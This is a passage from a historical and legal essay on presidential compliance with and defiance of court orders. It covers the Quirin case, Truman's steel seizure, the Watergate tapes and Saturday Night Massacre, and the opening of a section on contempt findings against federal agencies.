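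Royall and Biddle visited Justice Owen Roberts at his Pennsylvania farm on 23 July to arrange a hearing, and the Supreme Court met in a rare summer session on 29 July. In the justices' private conference that morning, Roberts reportedly told his colleagues that Biddle feared Roosevelt would have the men executed whatever the Court did. Stone, now chief justice, reportedly replied that this would be "a dreadful thing". The story appears to come from Justice William O. Douglas, who told it some twenty years later.

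Biddle was prosecuting the men before the commission and would argue against them in the Supreme Court that day. Even if he was sincerely alarmed, it was improper by ordinary standards for him to tell a justice privately that his client might ignore the ruling. It is unclear whether he gave the warning at the farm, and there is no known evidence that Roosevelt asked him to pass it on.

The jailer in *Ex parte Quirin*, as the case became known, was Brigadier General Albert Cox, the army's provost marshal in Washington. If the Court had ordered the men's release from military custody, Cox would have faced the same choice as General Cadwalader at Fort McHenry, except that his order would have come from the full Supreme Court. He never received such an order, because on 31 July the justices unanimously upheld the commission's authority. Six of the men died in the electric chair on 8 August. Roosevelt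 had commuted the sentences of Dasch and another man who had cooperated.

The Court published its reasons on 29 October, nearly three months after the executions. It held that Roosevelt's proclamation could not stop judges from asking whether it applied to these prisoners, a small rejection of his claim. It then distinguished Lambdin Milligan, a civilian living in Indiana, from men who had secretly entered the country for an enemy army. The defence had also questioned whether Roosevelt followed the procedures Congress laid down for military trials. The justices admitted that they agreed on the result of that argument but not on the grounds.

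No one can show that Biddle's warning changed a vote. The justices had other reasons to side with Roosevelt. The prisoners had admitted arriving by submarine with explosives, the country was at war, and several justices were close to the administration. Felix Frankfurter, for example, had privately advised the secretary of war on the makeup of the commission. Jackson, who had been in the White House when defiance came up in 1935, was now on the Court. He hardly needed a threat to side with the president, since he drafted an opinion arguing that judges should not review the president's treatment of enemy prisoners at all.

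The warning may have had more effect on the timing of the ruling. The justices announced a result two days after argument began, before they had worked out their reasoning, and six of the men had been executed by the time Stone finished writing the opinion. By October, accepting Royall's procedural argument would have meant admitting that the Court had let six men die after an unlawful trial. Even without Biddle's warning, though, the justices would have been under pressure to rule quickly because the commission was about to finish its work.

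### The effect of an unused threat

It is not certain that the justices knew in 1935 what Roosevelt was planning, though Vladeck thinks they may have heard about it. They certainly knew that the government might rely on immunity, because its brief argued that Congress had already withdrawn consent to gold-clause suits in 1933. Newspapers had also reported talk of enlarging the Court. But Hughes had his own reasons to worry about the economy. On 2 February, and again a week later, he had the clerk announce that no gold decision would come the following Monday, an unprecedented step apparently meant to calm the markets.

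The effect on Roosevelt's own officials is easier to trace. By the time the Court ruled, a regulator had agreed to close the exchanges and the Treasury had its papers ready. Morgenthau had won an argument about how to prepare and then helped carry out the plans. Each could tell himself he was planning for a contingency, and because the government won, none had to decide whether to carry out a proclamation that conflicted with the Court's judgment. Biddle went further in 1942 by warning a justice, but he too never had to choose between Roosevelt and the Court.

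A president who threatens defiance can also avoid the consequences of carrying it out. Open defiance might have led Congress to impeach Roosevelt or voters to turn against him, and a court could have held General Cox in contempt. A private warning carried none of these risks, and if it did influence the justices, their opinion would look the same as one they had reached freely. Truman had no such protection in 1952, when the Court ruled against his seizure of the steel mills and he gave them back.

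## The steel seizure, 1952

On 2 June 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills, and he gave them back the same day. Truman believed a shutdown would endanger American troops fighting in Korea. Finkelman treats the case as a model of a president accepting a ruling he thought was wrong. The Court's order was addressed to Truman's commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, who had been running the mills reluctantly.

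### Sawyer takes the mills

The steelworkers' contracts expired at the end of 1951. A federal wage board recommended a raise of 17.5 cents an hour in three steps, along with better holidays and other benefits. The companies wanted a large increase in steel prices in return, and Truman's advisers thought that would wreck their efforts to control inflation. After postponing its strike four times, the union set it for just after midnight on 9 April.

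A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Sawyer to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. A photograph at the Truman Library (1952) shows Sawyer signing the orders to 74 companies. The executive order let Sawyer decide which mills to take, set pay and working conditions, and return a mill once he judged that the government no longer needed it.

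Sawyer changed little about how the mills operated. He appointed each company's president to manage its plants for the government. Benjamin Fairless of United States Steel accepted under protest and promised to go to court. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning in a message reproduced by the Truman Library. He called the seizure "the least undesirable of the courses of action" and invited Congress to legislate if it preferred another solution.

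Sawyer was an unlikely person to run a nationalised industry, and he later titled his memoirs *Concerns of a Conservative Democrat*. Time magazine reported that he told a television audience he hoped to return the mills soon and "reluctantly" announced that the union would get at least part of what it wanted. The magazine portrayed him as repeating a position set by the government's wage and price officials.

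Sawyer was slow to raise wages. On 12 April he promised to change nothing while the two sides were talking. After the talks failed, he said on television on 20 April that there would "certainly be some wage increases", but that he had not decided how large they would be. Three days later he asked Roger Putnam, the head of the Economic Stabilization Agency, to draft the new terms. Putnam was to get the attorney general's approval, and Sawyer would then submit the terms to Truman. Sawyer also planned to announce that he was relying on Putnam.

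Under this arrangement, four officials would share responsibility for any increase. Sawyer had reason to be careful, because an appeals court had held him in contempt the year before in *Land v. Dollar*, a dispute over a shipping line.

### The hearing before Judge Pine

The companies sued Sawyer rather than Truman, because courts had long preferred to give orders to a president's subordinates. On 9 April Alexander Holtzoff, a federal judge in Washington, refused them an emergency order. They tried again when a wage increase seemed imminent. A vice-president of United States Steel swore that the company could never take back an increase once the government had granted it, and the company asked the court at least to freeze wages.

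Judge David Pine heard the case on 24 and 25 April. Holmes Baldridge, the assistant attorney general representing Sawyer, wanted a week to answer the companies' briefs. Pine would allow this only if the government did not change wages in the meantime, and Baldridge said he could not promise that.

Baldridge argued mainly that Pine did not need to decide whether the seizure was constitutional, because the companies could sue for compensation later. But he conceded that the right to compensation depended on the seizure being lawful, and the companies argued that it was not.

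Pine was more interested in where Truman's power came from. Baldridge admitted that no statute authorised the seizure. He argued that the Constitution limits Congress to the legislative powers it lists but gives the president all executive power, including whatever an emergency requires. When Pine asked whether that power was unlimited in a great enough emergency, Baldridge said he supposed so, if one carried the argument to its logical conclusion. He said only elections and impeachment limited the president, and agreed that courts could not review whether an emergency existed.

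On the first day Pine also asked what would happen if Truman told Sawyer to arrest Baldridge and execute him in the morning. Baldridge replied that he would have a remedy if a statute protected him, but he could not think of such a statute. The next day he offered *Ex parte Merryman* as the closest precedent, saying that Chief Justice Taney had considered himself powerless to enjoin the president. Pine corrected him, saying that Taney had yielded to the army's superior force without denying that the court had the power to act. When Pine asked about a president seizing Baldridge's house, Baldridge declined to answer.

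Baldridge also argued that Sawyer was the president's "alter ego", so an injunction against him would be an injunction against Truman. He relied on *Mississippi v. Johnson*, in which the Supreme Court had refused to enjoin Andrew Johnson. Pine reminded Baldridge that he was appearing as Sawyer's attorney. Baldridge warned that if Pine enjoined Sawyer, Truman could immediately appoint someone else to run the mills or run them himself. Pine said he would deal with that if it happened.

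Truman backed away from this theory in a public letter on 27 April, which the Truman Library reproduces. He accepted that the Constitution limited his powers, particularly where it protected individual rights, but he still defended the seizure and said many of his critics had misunderstood the facts. His own earlier remarks had also done damage. Ten days before the letter, he had asserted a power to take over newspapers and radio stations, according to a note in the Truman Library's record of a later news conference.

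### The injunction and the ruling

Pine ruled for the companies on every point. The government had cited earlier presidents who seized businesses without a court stopping them. According to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*, Pine bluntly rejected that argument. He had already told Baldridge that a thief who takes your wallet does not create a precedent for taking it lawfully.

On 30 April Pine issued an injunction forbidding Sawyer to continue the seizure or act under Truman's order. The appeals court suspended the injunction the same day, so Sawyer could lawfully keep the mills for the time being. But steelworkers had started to walk out, and on 2 May Truman (1952) telegraphed the company presidents, asking them to help restore production and to meet him and the union the next morning.

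The Supreme Court agreed on 3 May to hear the case without waiting for the appeals court's decision. It let Sawyer keep the mills in the meantime, but barred him from changing wages or conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. The workers had gone back to the mills, but because Sawyer complied with the order, they never received the wage increase he had promised on television.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for a six-to-three Supreme Court majority that Truman's power to seize the steel mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them and complained that the procedure in one was "much too cumbersome". In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and rejected the idea. Black did not think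 command of the armed forces gave the president power over steel mills at home. He wrote that settling the dispute by seizure was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers".

The Court affirmed Pine's injunction, which bound Sawyer. It did not issue an order to Truman.

The six justices in the majority did not fully agree on their reasoning, and each wrote an opinion. Fisher writes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* that only Black and William O. Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority to seize private property. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and the two other dissenters thought the military and economic emergency justified Truman's action.

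### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely more on Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on Black's. Jackson had helped Franklin Roosevelt plan for defeat in the gold clause cases and later became his attorney general. He wrote that advising a president had probably influenced his views more than legal doctrine had. The government cited his defence, as attorney general, of Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant. Jackson replied that a judge should not treat an advocate's statements as authority, even when the judge had been the advocate.

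Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them:

- A president acting with the express or implied approval of Congress is at his strongest, because he has his own powers and whatever Congress can give him.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The answer may then depend on circumstances more than on abstract law. Jackson gave Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus as an example.
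- A president acting against the express or implied will of Congress is at his weakest. He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject, so he wins only if Congress had no right to interfere.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to obtain steel and handle strikes. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* quotes his warning that courts must examine a claim to such exclusive power "with caution". The Center traces the framework's influence from the Nixon era to the War on Terror.

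Before any court decision, an agency lawyer can apply Jackson's test by checking whether Congress has authorised the president's instruction, ruled it out or said nothing on the subject. Lawyers may still disagree about what Congress's silence implies, but that disagreement no longer excuses disobedience once a judge has issued an injunction.

### The mills go back

On the day of the ruling, Truman wrote to Sawyer, citing the Supreme Court's decision and directing him to "relinquish immediately" the plants and other property, according to Time. Returning the mills was simple because the companies' own presidents were already running them. The news reached the union's president, Philip Murray, in Pittsburgh, and the strike began that day.

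The strike lasted 53 days, until 24 July, and involved about 560,000 steelworkers. A common estimate of the lost output is about $4 billion. Truman asked Congress for legal authority to seize the mills, but the Senate rejected the proposal by 54 votes to 26 on 11 June, as the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (1952) records.

Truman could still have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which lets a president ask a court to halt a dangerous strike for up to eighty days, but he never did. He had told Congress in April that using it would be unfair to the workers, who had already stayed on the job for more than a hundred days at their old wages.

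Defence Secretary Robert Lovett had sworn in April that losing steel production even briefly would have serious effects on the defence programme, and that a prolonged stoppage would be catastrophic. Finkelman says the strike did not hamper American forces in Korea. If he is right, obeying the Court did much less harm to the war effort than Lovett had predicted. Truman could not have known this on 2 June, when he gave up the mills despite Lovett's warning.

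### Why Truman complied

In his letter to Sawyer, Truman gave the Court's decision as his reason for returning the steel mills. He did not explain why he found that reason sufficient, so any fuller account of his motives is partly guesswork.

Truman had led people to expect that he would obey the Court. At a news conference on 1 May, a reporter reminded him that Senator Hubert Humphrey had said Truman would accept the Supreme Court's decision, according to the Truman Library. On 22 May Truman said he could not comment on a steel settlement "until the big Court down the street acts". These exchanges suggest that Truman, unlike Roosevelt in 1935, was waiting for the ruling rather than preparing to resist it. Defying the Court after that would have embarrassed him, but presidents survive broken promises, and this one probably mattered less than his political weakness.

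The public did not clearly support Truman. He wrote in his letter of 27 April that most of the letters he had received approved of the seizure, but people who write to a president don't represent the country well. Time reported that most of the country warmly welcomed Pine's decision. Many newspapers had attacked the seizure, and Baldridge's answers in court had made it look like a claim to unlimited power.

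Congress also gave Truman little support. Senators had tried in April to bar the use of federal money to run the mills, and Truman (1952) had answered that if Congress disliked his solution, it should supply another. After he had invited Congress to decide, he could not easily claim that he alone could save the country. The 54–26 vote came after he had complied, so it cannot explain his decision, but it suggests he would have had little support for keeping the mills. He would also have had difficulty portraying the Court as a partisan enemy, because he and Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices, and two of his own four appointees had voted against him.

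Truman also had a weaker case for emergency action than Lincoln did in April 1861, when the capital was cut off and Congress was not sitting. Truman was fighting a war thousands of miles away, Congress was in session, and the law gave him another way to delay the strike. The full Supreme Court ruled against him after hearing his lawyers, whereas a single judge had challenged Lincoln.

If Truman had told Sawyer to keep the mills, Sawyer would have risked a second contempt finding to carry out a policy he didn't much like. He might well have refused, but there is no evidence that Truman ever considered asking him. Appointing someone else, as Baldridge suggested, would not have solved the problem, since the injunction could have reached a replacement too.

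Defiance would also have been hard to carry out. Lincoln's army held John Merryman in a fort, but Truman controlled the mills through company presidents who had gone to court to get them back. They could have stopped taking Sawyer's instructions as soon as the Court ruled. Truman might have sent soldiers to occupy the plants, but he would still have needed steelworkers to run the furnaces, and they were already on strike.

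## The Watergate tapes and the Saturday Night Massacre, 1973–1974

In 1973 a court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tape recordings. Nixon had taken the tapes into his own custody, so no subordinate could surrender them for him, unlike Truman's steel mills, which had been in other people's hands. But he needed subordinates to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor trying to enforce the order. On the evening of 20 October, two officials refused to dismiss Cox and a third agreed, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre. Three days later Nixon's lawyer told the court that the president would obey.

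### Nine conversations

In June 1972, burglars working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington, and White House aides helped hide the connection. By the following spring, senators no longer trusted the Justice Department to investigate the president's staff. They would confirm Elliot Richardson, Nixon's nominee for attorney general, only if he agreed to appoint a special prosecutor. Richardson chose Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor.

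In July 1973 a former aide revealed that Nixon had been recording his conversations. On 23 July Cox subpoenaed the recordings of nine conversations for the grand jury, which had to decide whom to charge. Nixon's former aides gave contradictory sworn accounts of these conversations, and the recordings could show who was telling the truth. John Dean, who had been White House counsel, testified that Nixon saw no problem in raising $1 million to buy the burglars' silence. The former chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, also remembered talk of the money but said Nixon had added that paying it would be wrong.

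Nixon refused two days later. In *Letter from Richard Nixon Declining to Produce Certain Tape Recordings*, Nixon (1973) claimed that a long line of presidents had held that courts could not compel them to produce anything. The best-known precedent, from 1807, was less helpful to him. John Marshall had subpoenaed Thomas Jefferson for documents in Aaron Burr's treason trial. Jefferson, as Finkelman recounts, angrily sent some of the papers, cut passages from them and held others back, and the trial went ahead with what he had sent.

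Judge John Sirica ruled against the president on 29 August. He addressed his order, *In re Subpoena to Nixon* (Sirica, 1973), to Nixon "or any subordinate officer, official or employee". He wanted to listen to the tapes in private, remove whatever the president was entitled to keep secret, and pass the rest to the grand jury.

A person who objects to an order of this kind normally has to disobey it, be held in contempt, and then appeal. Nixon instead asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus against Sirica. The judges agreed to consider it because they thought a president should not have to disobey an order to get it reviewed. They first tried to avoid a ruling by suggesting, on 13 September, that Nixon or his delegate go through the tapes with both Cox and the president's lawyer, Charles Alan Wright, and agree on what the grand jury needed. The lawyers met on three days but did not reach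 an agreement.

On 12 October 1973, in *Nixon v. Sirica*, five of the seven D.C. Circuit judges upheld Sirica's order with some changes. They rejected one of Nixon's two claims, that no court could give a sitting president an order, by citing the steel case, where the injunction named Commerce Secretary Sawyer but effectively restrained Truman. They wrote that courts should normally direct their orders to a lower official, and could not do so here only because Nixon had taken "personal custody" of the tapes. They reasoned that judicial review would be worth very little if a president could escape a court by acting personally.

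Nixon also claimed that he alone could decide which of his conversations were privileged. The majority accepted that presidents need confidential advice and that their conversations are presumptively private, but found that Cox had shown exactly why he needed these nine. Nixon had also let his aides testify about them in public, so little confidentiality remained to protect. The judges let Nixon list the passages he wanted to withhold, with reasons, so that Sirica would need to hear only the disputed ones. Judge George MacKinnon, dissenting, would have given presidents an absolute privilege. He relied on a memorandum prepared for Truman in 1948, which listed seventeen presidents whose administrations had refused information to Congress.

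The majority knew they could not force Nixon to comply. They declined to decide how a court might punish a president, and wrote that American courts "always assume that their orders will be obeyed". They suspended their ruling for five days so that he could appeal to the Supreme Court, but he let the deadline pass on Friday 19 October.

### The Stennis plan

Nixon proposed instead to prepare written summaries of the nine conversations and give them, with the tapes, to Senator John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat. Stennis would check the summaries against the tapes and then pass only the summaries to Cox. The court would never receive the tapes. Wright added the condition that Cox ask for no more tapes.

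Gerald Ford, whom Nixon had just chosen as vice president, called the plan "eminently sensible" and noted that Sam Ervin and Howard Baker, the leaders of the Senate's Watergate committee, had agreed to it (*Statement by Vice President-Designate Gerald R. Ford*, 1973). The plan had something in common with the settlement that the appeals judges had proposed in September, with the major difference that their proposal would have had Cox examine the tapes himself.

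Cox had good grounds for refusing. A trial judge might well reject a summary as evidence when a recording existed, and the D.C. Circuit had just ruled that the grand jury should have the best evidence available. Under the plan, the White House, which was under investigation, would write the first draft of the summary. By promising to ask for nothing more, Cox would also have given up his full authority under a Justice Department regulation (text held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library) to decide whether to contest a claim of executive privilege.

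No one outside the White House could have known how much that condition mattered. It would have barred a prosecutor who accepted Wright's terms from requesting the tape that ended Nixon's presidency, which recorded a conversation of 23 June 1972 and was not one of the nine.

Richardson had been looking for a compromise all week, but he thought the ban on further requests was unreasonable and had never agreed to put it to Cox. On Friday evening Nixon instructed him by letter to order Cox to make "no further attempts by judicial process" to get presidential recordings or notes. Richardson telephoned Cox and read him the words but added that he was not giving the order himself, so Cox was arguably under no instruction from his own superior.

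If Nixon had carried out the plan, he would have defied the court, because it had ordered him to produce tapes and he had decided to produce something else. He had also given up the lawful way to contest the order when he chose not to appeal.

### Saturday, 20 October

Cox called a press conference and said that he would not obey Nixon's instruction, that he rejected the Stennis plan, and that he would go back to court to make the president comply. His resignation would have suited Nixon better. Because Cox stayed, and because the attorney general had appointed him, Nixon had to find a Justice Department official to dismiss him.

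Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, telephoned Richardson and told him to fire Cox. Richardson asked to see the president and resigned that afternoon. His letter, printed with Nixon's *Letter Accepting the Resignation of Elliot L. Richardson as Attorney General* (1973), is mostly about the promises he had made to the Senate. He had said that the special prosecutor would be independent, that the attorney general would not "countermand or interfere with" the prosecutor's decisions, and that only "extraordinary improprieties" would justify removing him. Richardson did not accuse Nixon of breaking the law. He wrote that he respected the president's reasons but could not carry out the order after giving his word.

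Haig next called William Ruckelshaus, who had been deputy attorney general for 23 days. Ruckelshaus had been acting director of the FBI for part of that year, and what he saw of the Watergate investigation had persuaded him that Nixon was heavily involved in the cover-up. Ruckelshaus (2012), in *Bill Ruckelshaus*, recalled telling Haig that Cox had done nothing wrong and that the president was making a fundamental mistake. He had endorsed the "extraordinary improprieties" standard at his own confirmation.

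Haig pressed Ruckelshaus, saying that war had broken out in the Middle East two weeks earlier and the president could not risk a setback at home. He suggested that Ruckelshaus fire Cox now and resign the following week if it still troubled him, and reminded him that the order came from his commander in chief. Ruckelshaus replied that he would gladly put off his resignation for a week if Nixon would wait a week to fire Cox. Haig then asked whether the solicitor general was there.

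Solicitor General Robert Bork was third and last in the department's line of succession. He told Richardson and Ruckelshaus that the president had the power to dismiss Cox and that he himself was only the instrument of that power. Both men urged him to comply if his conscience allowed, because they were worried about the stability of the government. Bork then telephoned Haig from Ruckelshaus's office and agreed to fire Cox. He later told senators that he had meant to resign afterward so that nobody would think he had done it to keep his job. But Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him that the department needed somebody to run it.

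Nixon told Bork in the *Letter Directing the Acting Attorney General To Discharge the Director* (1973) that the government could not function if executive employees were "free to ignore in this fashion the instructions of the President". That is a sensible enough rule for running a department, but the instruction Cox had ignored was to stop asking a court to enforce its own order. Nixon also directed Bork to return the special prosecutor's work to the Justice Department, where he said he expected it to continue "with full vigor".

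Bork's two-sentence letter to Cox cited the rules that made Bork acting attorney general and gave no reason for the dismissal except the president's instruction.

Nixon's press secretary announced the news shortly before 8.30 that evening (Southern Illinoisan, *Atty. Gen. Richardson resigns over tapes fight*, 1973). FBI agents then sealed off the offices of Cox, Richardson and Ruckelshaus, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in Thoughts and Politics' *Nixon Forces Firing of Cox* (2017). The agents were acting on orders from the president's staff and controlled access to the files of the investigation into Nixon.

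Nobody in the White House seems to have settled whether Ruckelshaus had resigned or been fired. The press secretary said that Nixon had fired him, but Nixon wrote to Bork that he had accepted Ruckelshaus's resignation. Ruckelshaus has claimed both, "depending on the audience".

### Nixon gives way

Earlier that week, Ruckelshaus had predicted that Nixon would never fire Cox because the public would not stand for it. When Cox was fired, the public did object. Telegrams poured into Washington, newspapers that had supported Nixon called on him to resign, and members of Congress began to talk seriously about removing him. The Congressional Record (1973) lists a proposal to censure Nixon "without prejudice to impeachment" and another for the House Judiciary Committee to collect evidence of impeachable acts.

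On Tuesday 23 October Wright appeared before Sirica, who expected an argument about the Stennis plan. Wright instead said that Nixon would turn over the tapes, and that "this president does not defy the law". Nixon abandoned the plan three days after it had led to his attorney general's resignation.

His compliance was incomplete. About a week later his lawyers told Sirica that two of the nine conversations, a telephone call with his campaign director and a meeting with Dean, had never been recorded. In November they disclosed that eighteen and a half minutes were missing from the tape of a third, a discussion with Haldeman three days after the burglary. Court-appointed experts concluded that somebody had erased that part. The person responsible has never been identified, so it is not known whether the erasure was an accident or an attempt to defeat the subpoena.

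On 1 November Nixon announced that he would nominate Senator William Saxbe as attorney general. At the same event, Bork announced that he was appointing Leon Jaworski, a Texas lawyer, to replace Cox, according to a note to Nixon's *Remarks Announcing Intention To Nominate William B. Saxbe To Be Attorney General*.

### Whether Bork broke the law

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and three members of Congress sued Bork over the dismissal. In *Nader v. Bork*, Judge Gerhard Gesell (1973) ruled on 14 November that the dismissal was illegal. He held that Nader had no right to sue but that the members of Congress did, because they were considering impeachment and new laws to protect the investigation.

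Gesell based his ruling on the regulation, not on Richardson's promises to the Senate, which he thought had no legal force. Richardson had used a statutory power to issue a regulation that Cox could be removed only for extraordinary improprieties. Without it, an attorney general could have dismissed Cox at any time. A regulation of that kind binds the department that issues it for as long as it remains in force, and the Supreme Court had twice held that a department could not dismiss an employee in breach of its own rules. Bork freely admitted that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety.

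Bork also argued that cancelling the regulation on 23 October, with effect from 21 October, had abolished Cox's job even if the original dismissal was invalid. Gesell disagreed for two reasons. The regulation let the special prosecutor continue until he agreed that his work was done, so in Gesell's view nobody could abolish the office without the prosecutor's consent. And Bork had restored an almost identical regulation less than three weeks later. Gesell called the cancellation "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox while leaving everything else as it was.

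Gesell declared Cox's dismissal unlawful but did not order his reinstatement or any other action, because Cox had not joined the lawsuit and was going back to Harvard, and Gesell did not want to disrupt Jaworski's investigation.

The new regulation added one protection that made Jaworski harder to fire than Cox had been. Even if Jaworski behaved with extraordinary impropriety, Nixon could not have him removed unless certain congressional leaders generally agreed.

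### United States v. Nixon

In March 1974 the grand jury charged seven former aides and campaign officials with the cover-up. Jaworski subpoenaed recordings of 64 more conversations for their trial, and Nixon refused again. Sirica ordered him to comply, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case without waiting for the appeals court.

Nixon avoided giving a clear promise to obey the Supreme Court. In July 1973 a spokesman said that the president would obey a "definitive" decision, but neither the spokesman nor Nixon would explain the word. It might have meant any final ruling, or only one that was not decided by a close vote. At the hearing on 8 July 1974, Justice Thurgood Marshall tried to find out whether Nixon was leaving the decision to the Court. Nixon's lawyer, James St. Clair, replied that he was submitting the case for the Court's "guidance and judgment" on the law, but that the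 president had his own constitutional obligations.

On 24 July the justices ruled 8–0 against Nixon. He had appointed three of the eight, including Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion. His fourth appointee, William Rehnquist, had worked in Nixon's Justice Department and did not take part. The hints about a "definitive" ruling gave the justices a reason to seek unanimity, but, as with Biddle's warning in 1942, no one can show that they changed a vote.

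The Court first considered the argument that a dispute between the president and a prosecutor in his own Justice Department was not a real lawsuit. Sirica had rejected that argument because of the regulation, according to the opinion in Florida Southern College's *U.S. v. Nixon*, and the justices agreed. The regulation gave Jaworski the power to contest the president's claims of privilege, and it had the force of law until somebody revoked it. Burger noted that an attorney general could in theory do that. This casts some doubt on Gesell's view that the office could not be abolished without the prosecutor's consent, but not on his main holding that Bork was bound by the rule while it was in force.

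Like the appeals judges in 1973, the justices let Nixon appeal without first being in contempt. According to a summary in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *U.S. v. Nixon*, they reasoned that requiring contempt was inappropriate for a president and could itself lead to long litigation. On the main question, they held that executive privilege exists but is not absolute, and that a specific need for evidence in a criminal trial outweighed a general wish for confidentiality. Sirica would listen to the tapes and release only what was relevant. The Watergate Special Prosecution Force later took this to mean that it could disclose only what it had used in court.

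Nixon, who was in California, had hoped for a dissent, or at least an exception for national security. He recalled in his memoirs that he asked Haig whether the ruling left any "air", and that Haig told him it was "tight as a drum". He asked another of his lawyers, Fred Buzhardt, to listen to the tape of 23 June 1972, and Buzhardt thought it was fatal. Haig and St. Clair both advised compliance. That evening St. Clair read a statement in which Nixon said he was disappointed but would "comply with that decision in all respects".

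Gerhardt argues that Nixon briefly considered defiance and obeyed only once he saw that he could not survive it politically. This is broadly persuasive, since the House Judiciary Committee was about to vote on impeachment and approved three charges within a week of the ruling. Gerhardt also stresses that Nixon took two weeks to produce the tapes, and links his compliance to a visit on 7 August from Republican leaders, who told him he had almost no support left in the Senate. That date does not quite fit, because Nixon said in *President Nixon's Statement*, issued on 5 August, that he had already given Sirica the 23 June recordings. The visit can help explain why he resigned on 9 August, but not why he obeyed the Court.

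The 23 June tape, recorded six days after the burglary, showed Nixon approving a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to drop its inquiry. Nixon admitted that he had reviewed the tape in May but had not told his lawyers what was on it, so St. Clair had defended its secrecy before the Supreme Court without knowing its contents.

The Colorado Lawyer article points out that the ruling worked because Nixon complied. He held the tapes, and no marshal was likely to take them from the White House by force. If he had burned them on the afternoon of the ruling, the practical remedy would have been impeachment.

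### For and against Bork

The best defence of Bork is that the investigation survived. Cox's staff kept their jobs, Jaworski got the tapes Cox had wanted and many more, and the case reached the Supreme Court under a regulation that Bork had reissued. Ruckelshaus has written that nobody knows what would have happened if Bork had refused. Nixon might have made someone from the White House acting attorney general, and that person might have closed the investigation for good. Further resignations could have left the department without leaders during a foreign crisis. Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who had no reason to make things easy for Nixon, thought these risks were serious enough to advise Bork to go ahead.

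Unlike Richardson and Ruckelshaus, Bork had made no promise to the Senate about Cox. If he honestly believed that the president could dismiss any executive official, he had no personal commitment that required him to refuse the order.

But Bork did have a regulation to set against the order. Gesell's main holding was not obscure, and Bork was a former law professor acting as the country's chief legal officer. He could have told Haig that the rule forbade the dismissal unless Cox had done something seriously wrong, and that he needed the weekend to study it. Ruckelshaus had just shown that an official could offer to wait. A delay until Monday would have given the public time to react to two resignations while Cox was still in office.

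Bork's claim that he was only an instrument is the weakest part of his defence. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument from Amos Kendall in 1838. His argument that he was saving the investigation is much better, but it looks stronger now than it did that night. Nixon had told Bork to abolish the special prosecutor's office, and Bork did so. Public anger later brought the office back, but Bork could not have counted on that when he signed the letter.

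### What the refusals changed

Richardson and Ruckelshaus refused to fire Cox, but their refusals did not save his job. Nixon needed only one official willing to fire him and found one by early evening. Government lawyers who have resigned over orders since 2025 have faced the same problem, since another official could still carry out the order.

The resignations did make Cox's dismissal far more damaging to Nixon. Their effect is hard to separate from that of Cox, who had explained himself to the country that same day and might have caused an outcry on his own. But the Illinois paper's front page understandably led with Richardson's resignation rather than the firing. Nixon could portray Cox, who had served in the Kennedy administration, as a political enemy, but he could not say that about an attorney general he had appointed five months earlier. The White House seems to have understood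 the danger, because Haig suggested that Ruckelshaus fire Cox first and resign a week later, by which time he would already have carried out the order he was protesting.

The refusals also worked because other people could act on them. Sirica's order was still in force, Democrats controlled Congress and could impeach Nixon, and the press was free to report what had happened. Without these conditions, Nixon would have kept his tapes even though two officials had lost their jobs.

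President Ford made Richardson ambassador to Britain, and the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Elliot Lee* records that people celebrated his courage. Ruckelshaus needed about nine months to put his life back in order, and later returned to government to run the Environmental Protection Agency for a second time. Bork remained solicitor general until 1977. Ten years later President Reagan nominated him to the Supreme Court, and senators again asked him to explain his actions that Saturday. They rejected him 58 to 42, mainly because of his views on the Constitution.

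## Contempt of court against federal agencies, 1945–2017

The judges who ordered Richard Nixon to hand over his tapes in 1973 declined to decide how a court might punish a president who refused. Judges face a smaller version of that problem about once a week, when someone asks them to hold a federal agency or official in contempt. Most of these disputes concern late regulations, unpaid benefits or missing documents, and few reach the president. But there are enough of them to show what consequences subordinate officials usually face for disobeying a court.

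*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo 2018) is the first general study of these cases. Parrillo found that judges were willing to hold agencies and officials in contempt, but that higher courts almost never let them impose fines or jail terms, though they also avoided ruling that such penalties were unavailable. He concluded that contempt findings still deterred disobedience fairly well because officials were ashamed of them.

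### How Parrillo found the cases

The Supreme Court has never issued an opinion on contempt penalties against federal agencies, and the appeals courts usually decide such cases on narrow grounds, so Parrillo had to look at trial courts. His team searched Westlaw, a database of judicial opinions, and found more than 650 in which a judge seriously considered holding a federal agency in contempt. Nearly all dated from after 1945. In 67 of them, a court had made a contempt finding at some point, even if a higher court later overturned it.

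The team also searched docket sheets, which list the filings in each lawsuit, from about 1990 onwards. More than 1,400 suits included a contempt motion or similar proceeding, and fifteen of these had findings that the Westlaw search had missed. For about fifty of the most important suits, Parrillo obtained unpublished orders and briefs, about half of them from paper archives. He also interviewed about a dozen lawyers who had spent years suing or defending agencies.

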